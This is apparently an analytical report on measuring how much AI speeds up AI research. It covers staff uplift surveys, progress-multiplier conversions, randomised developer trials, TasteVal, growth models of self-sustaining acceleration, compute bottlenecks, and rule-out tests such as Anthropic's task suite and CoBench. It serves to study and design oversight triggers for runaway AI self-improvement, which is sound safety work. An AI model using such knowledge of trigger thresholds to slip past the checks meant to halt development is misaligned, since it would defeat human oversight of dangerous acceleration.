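Anthropic did not publish its own conversion from uplift to multiplier, but one can be estimated from its figures for Mythos Preview. It put the model's uplift at about 4 and the uplift needed for a doubling at roughly 40. If the multiplier equals the uplift raised to a constant power e, then 40^e = 2, so e is about 0.19 and an uplift of 4 gives a multiplier of about 1.3.

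This is an inference that assumes e is constant. Anthropic said only that the multiplier was below 2. If computing power limits research more as people work faster, e falls as uplift rises, and the multiplier for Mythos Preview would have been higher than 1.3.

Cotra derives a much lower requirement. To double overall progress, software has to advance about two to three times as fast. If experiments and researchers' work matter equally, the uplift has to be the square of that speedup, or about 4 to 9. But faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping progress at the doubled pace takes more and more uplift. After several months, the requirement reaches Cotra's figure of 10. A company that never updated its conversion would therefore come to overestimate its multiplier.

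Redwood Research puts the requirement at about 5.3 and believes the model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about 8. The table converts each figure into a constant e, then applies it to the spring uplift of 4 and to the uplift of 12 that Anthropic's staff were informally reporting by November.

| Source of the conversion | Uplift needed to double progress | Implied e | Multiplier at an uplift of 4 | Multiplier at an uplift of 12 |
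|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | 40 | 0.19 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Cotra | 10 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| AI Futures Project, according to Redwood Research | 8 | 0.33 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Redwood Research | 5.3 | 0.42 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

Brinsa reported a private estimate of just below 2, which suggests that Anthropic may have moved away from its April conversion by August. If the estimate referred to overall progress, the April conversion would require an uplift of nearly 40. If it referred only to software research, Redwood Research's formula would put overall progress at less than 1.7 times the pace without AI. Companies that report such a figure should say whether it refers to overall progress or only to software research.

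### What researchers report about themselves

The uplift of 4 is the median answer from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. The poll asked about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

Redwood Research's best guess for uplift in April was only 1.55, and it believed well-informed Anthropic employees would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. Its formula converts 1.55 into a progress multiplier of about 1.2, close to the 1.3 implied by Anthropic's figures. Anthropic combined a high uplift with a pessimistic conversion, while Redwood Research combined a low uplift with an optimistic one. This agreement is fragile because the two conversions diverge as uplift grows.

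Part of the problem is that "four times as much" can mean several things. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent said AI made the work three times as fast, but three different questions about value gave medians of only 1.4 to 2. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but might never have built it without AI. In a similar case at Anthropic, Claude made over 800 software fixes that an engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. Anthropic counts these fixes among the work that wouldn't have been done otherwise.

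METR considers value closer to what matters for AI research, though respondents find it harder to judge. It has several reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Its own staff, who know its earlier findings about overconfidence, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to reply.

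Anthropic's earlier surveys had more basic faults. METR reviewed one cited in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it gave little evidence about risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". The March poll at least had a much larger sample.

METR advises AI companies to ask about value and to survey managers or people who study productivity, as well as researchers. Repeating the same questions would also help, since a constant bias would distort every result in the same way. METR's respondents put their gain in value at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 a year later. But they gave the 2025 figure from memory, and a survey taken at the time might have produced a different one.

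### Code output

Code records don't depend on people's memory, but they measure the volume of code rather than productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

The share of code that AI writes is even harder to convert into a speedup. Redwood Research guessed in October 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of very low-value code. Such figures are mainly useful for showing when something changed. At Anthropic, output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude could run code itself, and climbed faster in 2026 when it could work alone for longer.

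### Randomised trials

A randomised trial can measure how AI affects productivity without relying on people's own estimates. The experimenter randomly chooses which tasks people may do with AI, then compares how long the tasks take. METR ran such a trial between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers still believed that AI had made them faster, and their estimates were about 40 percentage points too favourable on average.

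The slowdown in the first trial is weak evidence about current models, and METR began a new trial in August 2025. METR (2026) reported in February on data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, and 4% less for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero.

METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. The trial leaves out tenfold speed-ups like that because developers don't submit the tasks. Developers also found it hard to record their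 time when they worked on something else while an AI agent was busy.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This fits METR's explanation, because developers were holding back tasks of that kind. But the reanalysis can't include the tasks they never submitted.

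As AI improves, it becomes harder to find people willing to work without it, and their tasks take longer. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or without AI, but that trial would be less able to detect an effect.

An AI company could also give each new model to a random half of its teams first and compare them with the teams still using the old one. It could then multiply the gains from successive models to track how uplift is changing. This would avoid taking AI away from anyone, but teams that share code and results would make the difference harder to measure.

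### Controlled research tasks

Most of this evidence concerns coding, but researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running. AI could ease the shortage of computing power if it chose experiments better than people do. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a small language model. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

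Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same job with the same coding model, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard. If an expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's compute multiplier was 2. They tested 20 AI models, each six times per task. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

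In Redwood Research's formula, 2.3 times as much computing power for experiments would make overall progress about 1.3 times as fast, even if people worked no faster. This is only a rough guide, because doing each experiment in half the time is not the same as having twice as many chips. The conversions above are based on AI making researchers faster while computing power stays fixed. If AI also gets more out of each experiment, the multiplier for a given uplift in people's speed is higher than these conversions give. The company would have to avoid counting this benefit twice, because staff may already include better experiments when they estimate their uplift.

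The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Scores at the end of the 40 hours have doubled steadily, about every 14.6 months throughout. These trends can differ because a model may reach the expert's score much sooner without ending much higher. The time saved is probably more relevant for research limited by computing power, but a trigger based on TasteVal would have to specify one measure in advance.

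The tasks are also easier to automate than much of AI research, because they come with a quick and reliable score and Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves. When they withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, the compute multipliers of two models fell by half or slightly more, though four tasks are too few to be sure. The strongest human experts measured how much results varied by chance before they trusted an improvement, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely did. None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented method, but none of the experts' submissions did either.

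TasteVal compares how well AI alone and experts without AI choose experiments. A company needs to know how much AI adds to its own staff's work. That could be less if AI and the staff have the same strengths, or more if they catch each other's mistakes.

### Deciding how much of a faster trend AI caused

If the trend and the multiplier come from separate sources, an investigator can check whether AI's effect is large enough to explain the acceleration. The slope ratio compares current progress with progress in an earlier period, but the multiplier compares it with progress without AI, so the investigator needs to divide the current multiplier by the earlier one. If AI made progress 1.1 times as fast in the earlier period and makes it 1.7 times as fast now, it accounts for an acceleration of about 1.55 times between the two periods.

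Estimating how much AI speeds up research also requires ruling out other causes. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR examined Anthropic's staffing and training records, model performance and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. The remaining explanations are AI and research advances that people would have made anyway, such as Anthropic's possible late adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning. Interviews are the main way to distinguish between them.

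According to the website Globaia, the AI Futures Project converted METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration into a multiplier of about 1.7. If the pace has doubled, AI contributes a factor of about 1.7 and everything else about 1.15. Applying the same 80% to METR's full range for the pace, 1.3 to 3 times, gives a multiplier of 1.2 to 2.4 for AI alone, before allowing for error in the 80% itself.

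A multiplier calculated this way depends on the trend, so it can't be used to confirm it. Cotra's calculation has a similar weakness, because it starts from a doubling and works back to the uplift that would explain it, then compares that uplift with what staff report. The two figures, 10 and 12, are close, which is some evidence that AI is the cause. But Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and a reported uplift of 6 could have fitted nearly as well.

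### Whether a multiplier can serve as a trigger

Estimates of uplift for Mythos Preview ranged from 1.55 to 4, which gives progress multipliers from 1.1 to 1.8, depending on the conversion. Later reports put uplift at 12, for which the same conversions give 1.6 to 2.8, so whether a trigger set at 2 fires would depend on which conversion the company chose. Staff also have a reason to give a low answer if they know that a high one could halt their work. These problems make a multiplier too unreliable to justify a halt on its own.

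Low readings are more informative than high ones, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Even with the most favourable exponent Redwood Research considers plausible, the pace of progress doubles only at an uplift of 3.7. If careful surveys find an uplift of 1.5, a company can be fairly confident that AI has not doubled its pace, unless AI is also making its experiments much more efficient. Anthropic could no longer rely on this argument after March 2026, when its staff reported an uplift of 4. Its task-based tests had also begun to lose their value, and Benzinga (2026) reported in August that this had lowered the company's confidence that AI had not doubled the speed of its research.

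A multiplier doesn't need to be nearly as precise to support a rate trigger. Anthropic's clause requires only that automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of a doubling, and a multiplier between 1.6 and 2.8 is enough to show that. A high multiplier could also oblige a company to start an investigation before the trend has had time to change. The company would have to fix its survey questions and its conversion in advance, so that it could not adjust either after seeing the answers.

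## Finding the capability level at which feedback sustains itself

A progress multiplier measures how much AI speeds up research now. To choose a level for a level trigger, a company also needs to know how capable AI must be before the speed-up sustains itself, meaning progress keeps getting faster even if the company adds no staff or chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It could begin before AI R&D is fully automated, and full automation does not guarantee it.

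### A growth model with fixed computing power

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, start with a toy example. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double software efficiency, so the first doubling takes two months. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish it in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows down.

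To make this general, let R be all the research done so far and A the efficiency of the software:

$$A=R^{\,r},\qquad \frac{dR}{dt}=A^{s}$$

Here r is the returns to research, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. The second number, s, measures how strongly better AI raises research output. Each doubling of A multiplies the research done per month by 2^s. If AI contributes nothing, s is 0. Under full automation s is 1, because doubling the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. Putting the two equations together gives

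$$\frac{dR}{dt}=R^{\,rs}$$

If rs is exactly 1, research grows at a constant percentage rate. If rs is below 1, the growth rate falls over time. If rs is above 1, the growth rate rises, and in the equation research reaches infinity at a finite date, though real limits would intervene before then.

The model also gives the speed of growth. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, and AI does that research 2^s times as fast. With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much research as the last, but full automation (s = 1) doubles the speed of research, so each doubling takes only 0.89 times as long. Doublings get shorter once s exceeds about 0.83, so growth can run away before full automation. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much research, so even under full automation it takes about 1.35 times as long as the last.

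Amdahl's law implies that s can fall below the share of tasks that AI has automated. If AI already does 90% of the work ten times faster than people did, doubling its speed raises output by only 31%, so s has dropped to about 0.4. For s to stay high, AI must keep taking over new tasks.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software efficiency has grown with how fast research effort has grown. The best-known estimate, which Eth and Davidson take from Epoch AI, is for image recognition, where the computing power needed for a given result halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch measured research effort by counting authors who published on both computer vision and deep learning, and estimated r at 1.4.

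Eth and Davidson add Epoch's estimates for four other fields, which are less relevant to language models, and their own rough estimate for algorithms in general. Algorithms for large problems typically became 28% more efficient each year, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which suggests an r of about 4. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill, covers three subfields of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate an r of 1 for AI as a whole, assuming that efficiency and research inputs both triple every year. Their inputs include computing power for experiments as well as people.

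| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% range | Growth runs away if s exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | 0.71 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Not given | Impossible at s = 1 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 | Not given | 0.63 |
| Logic-problem solvers | 3.5 | Not given | 0.29 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Not given | 0.91 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 | Not given | 0.25 |
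| Three subfields of AI research | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.4–3.2 across the three | 0.53 to 0.83 |
| AI as a whole | 1 | Not given | 1 |

Most central estimates are above 1, but only one of Ho and Whitfill's three ranges lies entirely above it. The result also depends heavily on how one measures efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of efficiency growth from 1.5-fold a year, for initial training of small models, to tenfold a year, for all software improvements. If research inputs triple each year, the first implies an r of about 0.4 and the second about 2.1. The estimates are not independent, either. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, a later paper from Forethought, acknowledges that it and Eth and Davidson's report both draw heavily on the same figures from 2024.

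Eth and Davidson's best guess for r is roughly 1 to 4. They reason that the historical figures leave out gains made after initial training and most new capabilities, and that including either might double r. This is partly right, but those gains also took research. If that research grew faster than other research, as seems likely for work on fine-tuning and scaffolds, counting both the gains and the research would raise the estimate by less than they suggest.

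Chan and colleagues point out a bias in the other direction. Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period these estimates cover, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from having more chips. If so, r would be lower than these estimates when the supply of chips is fixed.

Progress can also accelerate at quite different speeds for the same r. In Chan and colleagues' example, in which the pace rises tenfold in 17 months, doubling the number of researchers makes research about 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that it at most doubles the speed, because people duplicate each other's work. If it exactly doubled the speed and r stayed at about 1.4, the tenfold increase would take about 23 months, and the condition for runaway growth would be unchanged.

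### Whether computing power would stop the loop

If the supply of chips is fixed and labour can't replace experiments, adding automated researchers eventually achieves very little. In the model's terms, s falls towards zero.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, which is how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, the shortage limits research output however much labour a company adds. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted between staff and chips from 2014 to 2024, as chips became much cheaper relative to wages. Their data had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

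Estimates of how easily labour can replace computing power depend on how computing power is measured. The elasticity of substitution was 2.58 when computing power was measured directly, which implies that labour replaces chips easily. It was about zero when the measure was the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, which implies that extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

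The data can't show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing power, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about nine times as much for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. Assuming the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

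Software progress can accelerate a lot even if the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is below 1. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers an elasticity of about 0.83, at which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast as today. This ceiling drops quickly as substitution gets harder. If labour and computing power matter equally at the start, the same formula gives a ceiling of 4 times today's pace at an elasticity of 0.67 and 2 times at 0.5. A doubling would fall short of the tripling that Davidson considers dangerous.

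The main reply to the bottleneck argument is that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many automated researchers and twice as many experiments of a given size. Because both inputs double, research output doubles too, whatever the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu's second calculation rests on the counterargument that the company will use the same improvements to make its best models more capable, so an experiment close to the frontier will need as much computing power as before.

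So a lot depends on whether small experiments remain informative. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But shrinking experiments a thousandfold is a one-off gain. To escape the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments, or find other ways to learn more from the same computing power. Eth and Davidson suggest several, such as catching bugs before an experiment starts, stopping it once the result is clear, and improving prompts and scaffolds, which takes little computing power.

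However, Josephson found in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at large scale also need the most computing power to discover and validate. Chan and colleagues conclude that the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that it is unclear whether they must.

Companies could study this level much more cheaply than outsiders could. The best test would give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, but this is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, and twice both. If doubling researchers alone would add almost no progress, a level trigger could reasonably be set higher. Companies could also check their records for how often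 methods that worked in small experiments failed in large ones.

### When returns to research fall

Even if computing power is no obstacle, r must eventually fall below 1, because software can do only so much on a fixed set of chips. Nobody knows how far away that limit is. Eth and Davidson compare AI with the human brain, which they estimate performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood. The largest AI training runs were already approaching 10^26 in early 2025. Closing that hundredfold gap would allow between six and seven doublings of efficiency, enough in Chan and colleagues' example to make progress about six times as fast. The room for improvement could be much greater, because software could become more efficient than the brain and the first fully automated researchers will probably take far more computing power to train than those runs.

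Growth could also stall earlier if AI improves only part of the process. Suppose two procedures each use half the computing power needed to train a model, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduces that procedure's computing needs to zero, overall efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary "growth spurts", especially in work where checking whether a change has helped takes few resources. A spurt could meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration for a while, so its start is hard to distinguish from the start of longer-lasting acceleration.

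### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether AI has already crossed the threshold. They split s into the effect of software efficiency on AI's capabilities and the effect of those capabilities on research output. With r = 1, they find that the loop sustains itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes research at least 15% more productive.

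Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported in March 2026, the gain is about 9% per point. This gives an s of about 0.56, well below the 1 needed for the loop to sustain itself if r is 1. But growth would already run away if r were above about 1.8, which is within all three of Ho and Whitfill's ranges for r.

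This probably overstates s. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, and it refers to a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Research output also rises by less than staff productivity. Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55 for converting productivity into output would lower s to about 0.31, and r would then have to exceed 3.2. On the other hand, both figures are averages since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues believe each new point of capability now adds more than earlier ones did. METR (2026), whose researchers Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill are among the paper's authors, describes the calibration as "very loose" and this link as the most uncertain one.

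Spending offers another way to estimate s. If a company divides its budget efficiently, the share it spends on running AI for research reflects how much its research depends on AI. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that, with r = 1, the loop sustains itself when this share reaches somewhere between half and all of R&D spending. No company publishes the share, but it may be rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research computing power devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. A company could track its own share every month without testing any model. It would still need a better estimate of how a more capable model compares with a larger number of copies of a weaker one, because the current estimate comes from a 2023 study.

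### Fast progress without runaway growth

AI research can speed up substantially well before it is fully automated. If AI automates 95% of research tasks, people can concentrate on the remaining 5%, which would get up to 20 times as much effort. At 75%, the figure Davidson links to a tripling of software progress, the remaining tasks would get up to four times as much. These multiples are upper limits, because AI's share of the work also takes time and experiments still need chips.

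Feedback adds to this even when it is too weak to sustain itself. The model above assumes that a company has a fixed number of staff and chips, but in practice both grow every year. If they keep growing at their usual rate, feedback eventually makes software progress faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-rs}$$

An rs of 0.5 doubles the pace, 0.67 triples it, and 0.8 makes it five times as fast, but none of these values produces runaway growth. With Cunningham and colleagues' r of 1, the two estimates of s above, 0.31 and 0.56, multiply the pace by about 1.4 and 2.3. So a company could set off Davidson's rate trigger while its feedback loop has only half the strength needed to sustain itself.

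Software progress reaches the higher pace gradually. If research inputs triple each year and rs suddenly rises from 0 to 0.67, the pace takes about 15 months to double. It would also fade if staff and chips stopped growing. Stopping that growth would be a useful way to tell the two kinds of acceleration apart, but it would be difficult to do.

Full automation can make progress faster even if diminishing returns eventually slow it. Eth and Davidson suppose that software initially doubles every month and that r is 0.7. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. That is perhaps comparable to the current yearly gain from software and hardware together. In a more extreme case, software initially doubles every three days and r is 0.9. The first year brings about five years' worth of progress at today's rate, the second about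 one and a half years' worth, and the third about one.

By contrast, growth that only just runs away would accelerate slowly. Suppose r is 1.2, AI R&D is fully automated, and software starts by doubling every four and a half months, which is Chan and colleagues' estimate of the recent pace. Progress would take about 21 months to double in speed and about three years to become ten times as fast. For at least the first year, the extreme case that fizzles out would be far more dangerous. A company therefore shouldn't treat rs = 1 as the threshold for danger. It also has to consider how fast progress will be when AI reaches a given level, and how much further AI could improve.

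Forethought estimates a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years. In its simulation, software accounts for half of recent progress and computing power stays constant, so three years of overall progress requires about six years' worth of software progress.

### Why no single capability marks the threshold

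*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes the threshold with a reproduction number, as in epidemiology. This number rises with how much a gain in AI boosts later research and falls as further progress gets harder. When it is above 1, gains grow from one development cycle to the next. In the simple model, the number is rs.

Burtsev's version also accounts for how much of AI's potential contribution survives review, testing and integration into the next model. Suppose r is 1.4 and s would be 0.9 if a company could use everything its AI produced. The reproduction number would be 1.26. If human reviewers can handle only half of that contribution, the number falls to 0.63. The company could then cross the threshold by automating code review, without a new model, and a capability test would show no change.

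The threshold also depends on the supply of computing power. A more capable model can earn more revenue, which pays for more chips, which help to build the next model. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to the software loop and find that the two together can sustain an acceleration that neither could alone. A company with fast-growing revenue might therefore cross the threshold with a weaker model than a company with a fixed number of chips, although the time needed to build data centres would slow the economic loop.

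Companies also learn from each other's research. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each also gains 0.4 from the other's. Their combined reproduction number is 1.1, so the feedback sustains itself. But each company, looking only at its own research, would conclude that it was safely below the threshold of 1. A regulator would need data from both companies to notice this.

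Crossing the threshold also wouldn't be obvious at the time. In Burtsev's model, the extra gain from feedback can multiply by at most the reproduction number each development cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.1, the extra gain would take at least seven cycles to double, or nearly two years if each cycle lasts three months.

Full automation is therefore a poor level for a trigger meant to give a warning. Yet Anthropic's level clause requires AI that can replace all its research scientists and engineers, and Google's clause, on its most natural reading, is similarly demanding. In the simple model, both describe an s of about 1. If r is above 1, as most of the central estimates suggest, growth could already be accelerating on its own before either clause is met.

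Setting the level low enough to be certain is not practical either. To allow for an r of 3.2, the top of Ho and Whitfill's widest range, a company would have to act at an s of 0.31, which Anthropic may already have reached by the lower of the two estimates above. Their highest central estimate, an r of 1.9, would put the trigger at an s of about 0.53. That seems a more reasonable starting point, provided the company revises it as it learns more about its own returns to research and its need for experiments.

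## Testing whether a model has reached the level

Nobody can yet reliably measure how much a model speeds up research, even after months of use. A company that wants to know whether a model is dangerous before using it has to settle for a more modest check, called a rule-out test. The tasks in this test are so much easier than what a dangerous model could do that a model that can't do them could not plausibly cause the acceleration the company fears.

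### How a rule-out test works

If a new model can't do most of these tasks, it won't triple the pace of software progress, because any model able to do that could do most of them. A high score doesn't show whether a model could triple the pace, because many harmless models may also be able to do easy tasks.

In Davidson's example of ten research tasks, a model counts as safe if it does fewer than five of them unaided, even if it might make AI progress 50% faster.

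Suppose a dangerous model can do 75% of all AI research tasks, and the ten tasks are a fair sample of them. With a bar of five, the company would miss the model only about one time in 50, compared with almost half the time with a bar of eight. The lower bar would cause some false alarms, since a model that can do half of all research tasks would reach it about 62% of the time.

Real tests are rarely fair samples, because their designers prefer tasks that a computer can score. This preference errs on the safe side if, as seems likely, a dangerous model finds such tasks easier than the rest of its work. But if all ten tasks require an ability that a model can lack and still be dangerous, such a model could fail all ten, and the estimate of one in 50 would be far too optimistic.

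Davidson expects the first test to be very easy and wants the company to design a harder one when models come close to passing it. Like the first, the new test must be too hard for current models but still easy for a dangerous one, and the gap between the two narrows as models improve.

If a model passes and the company still thinks it is harmless, Davidson proposes that the company pause development, give a few employees access, and measure the effect on their work with a randomised trial and a survey. If the company then decides to continue, it should review the decision every month for six months and set a new test that would make it stop.

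### Anthropic's task suite stops being informative

Anthropic used to rely on a suite of automated research tasks. Each had a threshold score, usually defined by how long a skilled person would need to match it. The table gives results from Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, with the highest threshold for each task.

| Task | Threshold | Human work it represents | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
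|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making chip-level code run faster | 300 times | 40 hours | 252 | 190 | 399 |
| Forecasting a time series (error) | Below 5.3 | 40 hours | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 |
| Speeding up language model training | 4 times | 4–8 hours | 16.5 | 34 | 51.9 |
| Teaching a simulated four-legged robot to move | 12 | 4 hours | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Building a compiler (complex tests passed) | 90% | 40 hours | 69% | 66% | 77% |
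| Second internal suite | 0.6 | Not given | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 |

Opus 4.5 had already beaten half of these thresholds, and Mythos Preview beat all but one. Anthropic concluded that the suite no longer gave any evidence that a model fell short of the dangerous level. Anthropic had stopped running the suite by September 2026 and assessed Mythos 5.1 without it.

Mythos Preview still fell short on the compiler. That would rule out danger only if every dangerous model could build such a compiler, and there is no obvious reason to assume this. Under Davidson's scheme, Anthropic should have paused at this point or already had a harder test. Anthropic's own policy required neither, and the company turned to less formal evidence.

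### A survey, a list of failures and one officer's judgement

Only one of the 18 people in Anthropic's survey thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level colleague. Even if they were a random sample of the research staff, that result would be consistent with up to about 27% of the staff thinking so. For the previous model, the numbers fell after Anthropic discussed the answers with respondents. It suspected the same would happen for Mythos Preview, but it didn't hold those discussions this time. Such discussions are a fair check only if Anthropic also questions the people who answered no.

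The survey was more useful for identifying the model's weaknesses. Respondents said the model was poor at managing ambiguous week-long tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities, judging which ideas were worth pursuing, and checking its own work. A harder rule-out test could focus on these weaknesses.

Anthropic also published examples of failures. In one session the model wrote a technical tutorial in which the user caught four factual errors, some of them after asking for a fact-check. It also reported that a training run had finished because it mistook the run's target for its progress. In another case a user asked whether Anthropic's API accepts two user messages in a row. The model gave two confident but contradictory explanations before the user told it to try, and a quick test settled the question.

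Anthropic found these cases by searching internal reports of problems, so they show that such failures happen but not how often. A similar collection of most human researchers' mistakes would also look bad. A careless model could still accelerate research, just as a researcher who makes mistakes but works many times faster than anyone else could greatly help colleagues who check the results.

The decision ultimately rested on the judgement of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who talked to employees and watched how research was going. Anthropic concedes that the basis for this judgement is hard to show outsiders, because the model does so well on any task defined clearly enough to serve as a test. An experienced observer can notice things that no test covers, but nobody else can repeat the observation, and it has no fixed threshold for deciding that the model has reached the level.

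Anthropic had relied on similar evidence in its February risk report, which covered Opus 4.6. METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It agreed that the risk was very low partly because of its own tests and partly because, after the model had been on the market for three months, nobody had publicly reported it automating research in any important field. A company deciding whether to use a new model in its own research doesn't yet have evidence from public use. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked that AI progress could accelerate substantially before research was fully automated.

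### CoBench

Anthropic has since built a test with a proper threshold, called CoBench. The model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents from a past date, and has to diagnose a problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved. Another model grades the diagnosis against the cause the engineers found, which is not in the snapshot. Anthropic thinks a model that could entirely replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and perhaps much more.

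According to Mowshowitz's review, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August risk report gave scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2, a stronger model kept for internal use. The best score was 22 points short.

Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably, so these percentages don't show what share of its real problems a model can solve. If the omitted problems made up half of the original set and Model 2 can solve them too, it would score about 81% on the whole set. The 85% line can still be valid if Anthropic chose it for the harder set, but Model 2 may be closer to replacing an engineer than its 62.8% suggests. Nobody can check the line against a model that can replace the staff, because none exists yet. Anthropic could give the same snapshots to engineers who hadn't worked on the problems and see how they score.

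CoBench can also rank models wrongly. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, though Anthropic's staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. One possible reason is that Mythos 5.1 runs shorter investigations on the same budget. A discrepancy that small doesn't matter when the margin is 22 points, but it would for a model scoring 80%.

The more basic limit is that Anthropic's 85% is a threshold for replacing the staff, so a low score does little to show whether the rate clause has been met.

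### METR's assessments of research judgement

Outside testers increasingly assess models for what METR calls researcher judgement. This includes foresight, predicting experimental results, and finding a way to tell whether an idea works when no score is available.

An external partner of Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos Preview a machine learning problem whose solution had never been published. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to come up with those four and make them work. The model missed the fifth because it ran short of time, judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. The problem was unusually well suited to AI because it gave fast, clear feedback.

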